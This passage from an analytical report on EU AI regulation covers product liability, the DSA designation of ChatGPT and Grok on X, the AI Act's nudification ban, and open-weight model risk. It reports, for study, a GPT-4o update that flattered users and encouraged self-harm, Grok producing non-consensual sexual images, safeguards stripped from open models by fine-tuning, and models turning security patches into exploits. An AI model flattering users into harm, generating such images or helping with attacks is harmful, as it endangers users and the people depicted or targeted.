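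The amended Act deals with one downstream harm much more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers companies that sell a system for this purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and deployers who use one to make such content. It applies regardless of training compute, so a company cannot avoid it by using a small model or a modification that takes little compute. This approach works well for a harm that lawmakers can describe precisely, but such a ban would be harder to write for a model that might help with thousands of kinds of cyberattack, many of which look like ordinary security work.

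### Compensation after harm

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability, so people who have suffered harm have to rely on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

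The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Software can also be a component of another product, and a model inside a dosing app would probably count as one. If a defect in the model makes the app defective and a patient is harmed, the patient can claim full compensation from either the app company or the model's developer. Whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. This protects the patient if the app company is bankrupt and gives the developer a financial reason to correct the model.

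The developer has a defence if the app's design caused the defect. If the model gave the correct dose but the app dropped the decimal point, the app company alone would be liable. The directive thus assigns responsibility according to whether the fault lies in the model or in the product around it, roughly in line with Calabresi's argument.

A patient could find it very hard to prove that a neural network is defective. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that neglects its duties under the AI Act may find it harder to defend itself against a claim, although courts have yet to decide which of those duties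 count as safety rules for this purpose.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. A client who loses money because of a lawyer's faulty AI summary or a rejected job applicant would have to sue under other rules. Individuals have no claim for damage to public debate, one of the main worries about models with many users.

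It is also unclear when a wrong answer is a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The revised directive also excludes information as such. A chatbot's developer could argue that bad medical advice is only information. The injured user could answer that the software, unlike a newspaper, produced the advice by malfunctioning. The user's argument seems stronger when a company sells the software to give medical answers, and weaker for a general chatbot that warns users not to rely on it.

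The directive mostly doesn't cover deployers, because they use products rather than make them. A patient who thinks a hospital relied on an AI system carelessly has to sue under national law and usually prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

Modifiers are more exposed to liability. A company is liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control, or if it sells its own chatbot built on a modified model. Neither rule depends on how much compute the modification used. The company that removed a model's safeguards with 3 × 10^19 FLOP might therefore have none of the AI Act's duties for model providers but still have to compensate someone its chatbot injured.

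## How the Digital Services Act makes large platforms responsible

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bases its strictest duties on the size of a service, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk rules start from a model's capabilities. When an online platform or search engine averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the European Commission can designate it as very large. The company that runs it must then identify and reduce the risks the service poses to society, however simple or advanced its technology. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counted 28 designated services after the latest round of designations in August 2026.

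### What a designated company must do

Article 34 requires the company to assess its systemic risks every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The DSA sorts the risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism and children's rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
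- gender-based violence and serious harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

The assessment must cover the design of the service, how people use it, and its "related systems", such as the software that recommends posts. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's restriction to the "most advanced" models and does not require an effect on the EU market. The hypothetical old chatbot's slanted election answers would fall within the third group of risks if the Commission designated the service.

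Article 35 requires the company to take effective and proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data to study systemic risks, and lets other researchers use data already public on the service. Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

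Cost is one reason to limit such duties to large services. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of up to €260 million for the yearly cost to a single large platform. For a service with 159 million users, that would be about €1.60 per user. A service with a million users would have less to assess, but even a tenth of the cost would come to €26 per user.

The company writes its own assessment, so the duty does little unless the European Commission checks it. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, even though the risk stayed much the same through four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of the advertisements used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The case concerns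 how Meta's services distributed the fakes, so it does not depend on whose model produced them. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach these findings, which Meta can still contest.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over six months, more than two and a half times the threshold. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* reported that the Commission then began to consider whether to designate it. But the heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT did not clearly belong to either category. Most conversations with a chatbot stay private, unlike posts on a platform.

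Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering queries, and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find information related to their request. Verfassungsblog argues that a written answer meets this definition because the law does not require a list of links. People also use chatbots to find information they used to look for on Google, so excluding chatbots would give more weight to the form of the answer than to its function.

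Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed classifying ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT, and users can set it as their browser's default search engine. These changes make it much easier to argue that ChatGPT searches "all websites" than it was when ChatGPT could answer only from its training.

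The word "intermediary" is a bigger obstacle. An intermediary carries or stores information that other people supply, but ChatGPT composes its answers and may include a mistake that appears on no website. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This is not very convincing, since storing feedback has little to do with searching the web. A better argument is that the DSA already treats Google Search and Bing as intermediaries, although both select and rank what people see. ChatGPT goes further by summarizing the pages it finds, but it is still finding other people's information in response to a query.

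OpenAI might benefit from being classed as an intermediary, because the DSA protects intermediaries, under certain conditions, from liability for information that their users supply. This protection suits a user's prompt much better than ChatGPT's answer. No court had interpreted how the DSA's definition of a search engine applies to generative AI when Verfassungsblog published its argument in February 2026.

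The Commission had hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August. By then OpenAI had reported a higher figure, an average of 159.1 million monthly search users over the six months to March. Also on 31 August, the Commission designated two platforms: Reddit, with 57.2 million users, and the game service Roblox, with 46.6 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that all three figures came from the companies.

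In the press release, which the business association EACCNY reprinted, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and reasons that it qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries "including by searching the web". This brief explanation does not address the argument about intermediaries, which OpenAI could raise if it challenged the designation in court.

The additional duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Slaughter and May expect the assessment required before major new features to be especially demanding for an AI company, because its models change often. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT every two months, it would have to decide six times a year whether the change was important enough to require a new assessment. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, so it will need to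 assess the risks of its advertising system and publish an archive of the advertisements.

Outside researchers will also be able to study ChatGPT's effects in more detail. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on which publishers ChatGPT cites and how often people follow its links.

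### Conversations that do not search the web

How much of ChatGPT the designation covers remains unsettled. The 159.1 million people used its search feature, but ChatGPT can also answer from what it learned in training, without searching the web. If a parent asks how much paracetamol a child can take, ChatGPT might look up a health service's advice or rely on its training, and the parent may not notice which. If the DSA covered only searches, OpenAI would have to assess the risk of ChatGPT giving a wrong dose when it searches, but not when it answers from training.

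The Commission has designated only part of an app before. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. The definition of a search engine also suggests a narrow scope for ChatGPT, since someone who asks it for comfort after a bereavement is not trying to search all websites.

However, the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and it gives the Commission power to examine "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Their argument is strong where chat and search depend on each other, for example when the same model decides whether to search and then writes the answer. It is weaker for long personal conversations that never involve the web, where many of the harms to mental health are likely to arise. OpenAI estimated that millions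 of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or emotional attachment, and these users were not necessarily searching for anything.

Even if chat is not a related system, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to be able to examine how OpenAI trained the model and how it selects and ranks sources, because both affect the search results. The Commission would then find faults in the model that also appeared in searches, but it might not find out if the model had encouraged a user's delusion over weeks of private conversation.

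The designation also covers a service, not the model behind it. A tutoring company that builds an app on the same model through OpenAI's API would take on the DSA's heaviest duties only if its own app were a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people through thousands of apps, none of which meets the threshold.

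### Grok and X

The question was simpler for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it was built into X, a platform the Commission had already designated. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could come under the DSA if a company integrated them into a designated service. X soon became the main test of that position.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it in a few words to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) puts the period at less than two weeks, or more than 200,000 images a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,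 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. These figures are the group's estimates, not findings by a court or regulator. X later added safeguards against the digital undressing of real people.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced formal proceedings against X on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X should have submitted a special risk report before introducing them. The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts. The British regulator Ofcom had opened its own investigation into images made with Grok earlier that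 month, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

The Brussels case therefore concerns X's decision to offer Grok to a mass audience, not a model's mere ability to generate such images. If xAI had offered the same model only through a small separate app, it might have broken other laws but would not have had these duties.

Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. She identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk because X considered its controls adequate. The reports treated child protection mainly as checking users' ages and limiting minors' access to X, which would not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploaded.

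According to internal documents she also cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. The size of the team suggests that X and xAI had little capacity to respond when users found a way around the filters, though it does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since software does most of the filtering.

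On 3 December 2026 the Grok investigation was still open, and the Commission had not held anyone responsible for the images under the DSA. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, although the Meta proceedings have already taken longer. On that estimate, a decision would come between July 2027 and January 2028.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for breaches of transparency rules, including deceptive blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine did not concern Grok. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. Any decision on Grok is likely to meet similar resistance.

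### The ban on sexualised-image tools

While the investigation was still open, outrage over Grok led EU lawmakers to add a ban to the AI Act on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban also covers realistic video and audio made without the person's explicit consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026 to providers of any size, including websites with only 500 users.

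The ban plainly covers a provider whose system exists to make such material. A general image editor that can also make it is a harder case. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the ban applies to such a system if the banned result is reasonably foreseeable and users can reproduce it without significant technical changes, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A provider would probably be in breach if its editor refused requests containing the word "undress" but complied when people described the same result in other words, particularly if the provider had received complaints and done nothing.

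Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Possible measures include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. The provider must also prepare for attempts to get around its safeguards, but it does not have to guarantee that no banned image will ever appear.

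The ban does not apply to cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or to edits that expose no more of the person, such as changing the background of an existing intimate picture. A company or professional that uses an AI system breaches the ban only if its purpose is to make the banned material. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour purely for private use is probably not covered, because the AI Act does not count private users as deployers. According to the recitals, criminal law may also apply to such conduct, and for private users it is likely to matter more than the ban.

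The Commission used the DSA alongside the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps from the day the ban began to apply. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding such apps through their services. This makes sense because the maker of a small app may be hard to trace, while the app stores and search engines that lead people to it are run by large companies with staff in the EU. Providers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

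NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the law, but the report shows how much its effect depends on enforcement.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced its existing one. Her case is strong on X, because the DSA already required X to assess Grok before adding it. But the DSA's heaviest duties do not apply to small undressing websites, and they do not forbid any particular tool. The new ban fills both gaps. It cannot settle who is responsible for the images Grok made in early 2026, because it did not yet apply then.

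### Who enforces the AI Act inside a platform

A general-purpose model built into a designated service comes under both the DSA and the AI Act. Because the DSA already requires the company to manage the service's risks, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model. Theft of the model's weights is a likely example, because a search engine's risk assessment would not normally examine how secure they are.

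The presumption in Recital 118 is of limited help to a company that also offers its model elsewhere. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which is not part of ChatGPT's search service, so it needs an AI Act assessment for those customers anyway. The presumption also depends on whether the DSA applies to the company, regardless of how good the company's risk assessment is. This is risky because an assessment can omit the model entirely, as X's reports did with Grok, according to Vergnolle. A recital also cannot cancel duties that the AI Act's articles impose.

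The amendments of July 2026 give the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on two kinds of finished system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model, where both come from the same company or group. The second is a system that is, or forms part of, a very large platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026), these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

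| System | Who enforces the AI Act's rules on it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Grok inside X | AI Office |
| A small company's legal assistant, built on another company's model | National authority |
| A chatbot in a designated platform, built on another company's model | AI Office |
| A medical device that a developer builds on its own model | National authority |

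The medical device falls under an exception to the rule about a company's own model. The other exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also has no exclusive power over a separate company that only uses one of these systems. If a retailer uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, a national authority supervises the retailer while the AI Office supervises OpenAI.

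The AI Office can demand documents, inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and require it to keep data. It can accept binding commitments instead of continuing a case. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that does not cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. A single enforcer is useful when the same chatbot operates in 27 countries, but a regulator that sees harm in its own country may have to wait that long to learn whether anyone will investigate.

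### Harms that come from the combination

Hacker and colleagues argue that assessing a model and a platform separately can miss harms that arise only when a company combines them. They call for "interwoven assessments" and doubt that, without them, a DSA assessment can capture all the systemic risks from AI, as Recital 118 assumes it can. They also criticised the Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendments for leaving advance investigations of combined services to the staff who enforce the DSA.

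An invented example shows what separate assessments could miss. Suppose an image model produces an illegal picture in one of every 10,000 requests and receives a million requests a day. In a private app, it makes 100 such pictures a day, and each is seen mainly by the person who requested it. On a social network where the model posts its replies publicly and each reply gets 2,000 views, the same 100 pictures get 200,000 views a day:

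> Views of illegal pictures = requests × failure rate × views per picture

Tests of the model would measure the failure rate, and the platform's records would show the average number of views, but neither alone would give the total. The total could also grow faster than the number of requests if people who see the pictures copy the idea, or if the recommendation software promotes the pictures because they attract attention.

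Grok is only partial evidence for this argument. Article 34 already required X to examine related systems, and X and xAI were close enough to share the relevant information. If Vergnolle is right that X should have assessed Grok, then X misapplied the law, and enforcing the DSA might have been enough to prevent that.

The argument is stronger when a platform licenses a model from an unrelated developer. The developer may not know how the platform will display or recommend the output, and the platform may receive a description of the model but not its detailed test results. Each company could then assess the risks competently and still underestimate the harm. A joint assessment would be expensive for a developer with many customers, but lawmakers could instead require the two companies to exchange failure rates, abuse reports and figures on how widely the output spreads.

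The Commission is well placed to compare the two assessments because it enforces both laws against designated services, and the AI Office is legally part of it. But the amended AI Act allows information that the AI Office collects with its new powers over AI systems to be used only for the purposes of that Act. If an inspection of a chatbot uncovered evidence that a platform had ignored a risk, the officials handling the DSA case would probably have to request the evidence again.

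## Who is responsible for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act base their duties on. It can't recall copies, keep its safeguards in place or count the model's users. The developer can still act before release, and afterwards hosting sites can act where people download the model and cloud companies can act where customers run it on a large scale. However, EU law places nearly all the duties on the developer.

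### What a developer loses at release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but only people who chose to install it would benefit.

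Governments also lose the option of cutting off access to a model through its developer once the weights are released. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). No company could disable copies on other people's computers.

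People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Most people who use open-weight models with their safeguards removed did not modify the models themselves. Removing safeguards from the largest models takes expertise and computing power, but only one team has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

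Rules that depend on user numbers work badly for open-weight models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not register with the developer. A model that thousands of European firms rely on could therefore have no registered business users, and the AI Act's presumption of high market impact would not apply to it. The Digital Services Act's threshold does not help either, because it applies to services and not to the models behind them. Training compute still works as a trigger because it does not depend on users.

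### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

According to the European Commission, the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from its documentation and representation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
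| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, for a provider based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents and security | Not required | Required |

To qualify under Article 53(2), which Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) quotes, a provider must not only publish the weights but also release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish information on the model's architecture and use, and it may not charge for the model.

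A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use fails the test. So does one that requires a company to get a further licence once its product passes a certain number of active users, as Slaughter and May explain. A developer would therefore lose the exemption if its licence required the companies behind the most popular products built on its model to accept extra safety terms, even though the law is itself concerned with reach.

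The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that publishing them makes them more transparent. Anyone can inspect the weights, so there is less need for a confidential file describing them. But the weights do not reveal the training data, which is a good reason to keep the developer's duty to summarise it.

That reasoning does not extend to systemic risk. Being able to inspect a model does not make it less useful for a cyberattack, and the provider cannot withdraw an open model if inspection reveals a danger. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for an open model than for a closed one.

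### Duties after release

The developer remains the provider of a model with systemic risk after publishing it, so its duties continue, and some are still practical. The developer can test modified versions that people post in public. Tse and colleagues suggest that it also watch for abuse of similar models through its own API, since people running private copies may be misusing them in the same ways. It can report an incident only if somebody tells it about one. Protecting the weights from theft, which matters a great deal before release, serves no purpose afterwards.

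Reducing the risk is much harder than assessing it. Nearly all effective measures must be taken before the weights are published, so for an open model the duty is mostly to decide whether and when to release them. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced team could make it do after modifying it, and capping dangerous capabilities at a lower level than for a closed model.

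The law offers much less recourse against the person who removes the safeguards, who will usually use far less compute than the one-third threshold for modifiers. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Responsibility could reasonably be divided so that the developer answers for whether the model is acceptable without its safeguards, and anyone who publishes an unsafe version answers for publishing it.

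### Developers outside the EU

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A download counts as placing a model on the market, so a developer in Beijing is a provider under the Act if people in the EU can download its model. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must appoint a representative in the EU.

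A company with no office, staff or money in Europe could ignore a fine from the Commission. The Commission has more influence over a developer that also sells API access to European customers, as many do, because that developer has revenue to lose. The Commission could also restrict the model's availability on the EU market. European companies would then have to stop selling products built on it, but people with private copies of the model could keep using them.

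A developer may instead prohibit use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds on the model anyway and so becomes its provider, the company would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the licence does not let everyone use the model freely.

### The marginal-risk test

Whether a developer should release a model depends on how much harm the release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed measuring this as marginal risk, meaning the misuse that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the test in six steps:

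1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work against it.
4. Produce evidence of the harm that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In simplified form:

> Marginal harm = harm with the model − harm with existing tools − harm that new defences prevent

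Suppose a type of fraud costs €100 million a year, and that the release of an open model would raise this to €130 million if nobody responded. Banks respond, partly by using the same model, and prevent €12 million of the increase, so the marginal harm is €18 million a year. The €12 million should include only the effect of new defences, because the first two figures already reflect the old ones.

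The estimate of marginal harm can depend on what is compared. Suppose a closed model with the same abilities is already on sale, but its developer's filters and account bans stop most fraudsters. Comparing only the two models' abilities would put the marginal harm at zero. But the €100 million already includes the small amount of fraud that gets past the closed model's safeguards, so releasing an equally able model without those safeguards would still add €18 million.

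The harm attributable to a release also depends on how soon a rival would publish an equivalent open model. If a rival will do so two months later regardless, this release accounts for only about €3 million of the harm. That argument is valid for a single developer, but if every developer relies on it, none will withhold its model.

Small increases in harm can also accumulate across releases. If ten releases each raise the potential harm by 5% over what was possible just before, the total increase is 63%, although no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend. A regulator could do this by comparing each release with an early baseline as well as the latest one.

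In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found weak evidence of marginal risk for several. It gave using AI to find software flaws automatically as an example of low marginal risk. It also warned that the risk would change as models improved, and the evidence has since changed most for hacking.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open models with earlier closed models that performed equally well. It covers 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. No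 one was defending the simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings, and the table sets them beside AISI's.

| Published | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models | Source |
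|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The groups use different tests, so the rows do not form a single trend. AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026, reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 appeared. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the ability available to everyone had risen.

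A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Low prices make repeated attacks affordable, and some of the attackers of autumn 2026 used cheap open models. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

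These results suggest that an open release usually removes controls on an ability that closed developers had been rationing or monitoring for some months, and rarely introduces an entirely new ability. The marginal harm then depends on how well those controls worked and whether defenders used the months to repair their systems.

### Whether built-in safeguards last

Open-weight models would carry much less risk if their safeguards survived modification. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested how well 21 open models kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. Every model, including five with additional defences against tampering, failed badly against at least one kind while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. The main comparison used fairly small models, of up to eight billion parameters.

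Hossain and colleagues also found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore this knowledge, more than earlier studies had tried, and harmless further training did not bring it back. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

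Filtering seems to work well for whole fields of science but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because repairing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Tse and colleagues point out that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it in a prompt. Filtering is the best safeguard available, but it protects much better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, where the recent evidence of harm is strongest.

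Some developers release models whose safeguards are weak from the start. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models used for comparison. AISI's testers reported that the safeguards on the open models they examined barely hindered them.

### The dispute over open release

In summer 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) summarises their argument that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security, and that lawmakers should therefore target particular risks instead of imposing sweeping restrictions. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft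 rents out computing power.

Outside scrutiny is one of the stronger arguments for open weights. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights, and AISI uses open models for part of its work. Outsiders can also check a developer's statements about a model without asking permission. But when someone finds a flaw, each company running the model still has to install a corrected version.

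Dependence on a few suppliers is another concern. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers supply about 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but Anthropic's shutdown in June supports the point, because customers around the world lost two models after a decision in Washington. They could not have lost copies on their own computers this way. Businesses can depend on open models because released copies cannot be withdrawn, but that also applies to dangerous models.

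People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would manage.

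Others start from the fact that Chinese developers will publish models anyway. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which usually means legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. A safer American model could reduce accidents among the many businesses that choose it, but it would do little about deliberate misuse because attackers can pick the model with the weakest safeguards.

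Developers can also widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time and lets the developer reconsider before the weights are public. But Epoch AI's Firefox result came after that process, which suggests that staging delayed public access to the model's hacking ability without removing the ability.

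### What hosting sites can do

Most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. The operators of these sites can see who uploaded a file, how the uploader described it, and which accounts download it. They cannot tell from the weights alone what a model will do, and they cannot see what happens to it after the download.

Research on this problem is fairly new. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) examines how sites that host AI models moderate what users upload. These sites make AI easier to use for hundreds of thousands of people, but the models they host also have many harmful and illegal uses. Models are harder to moderate than posts because a moderator can read a post, while a model may produce millions of different outputs, most of them harmless.

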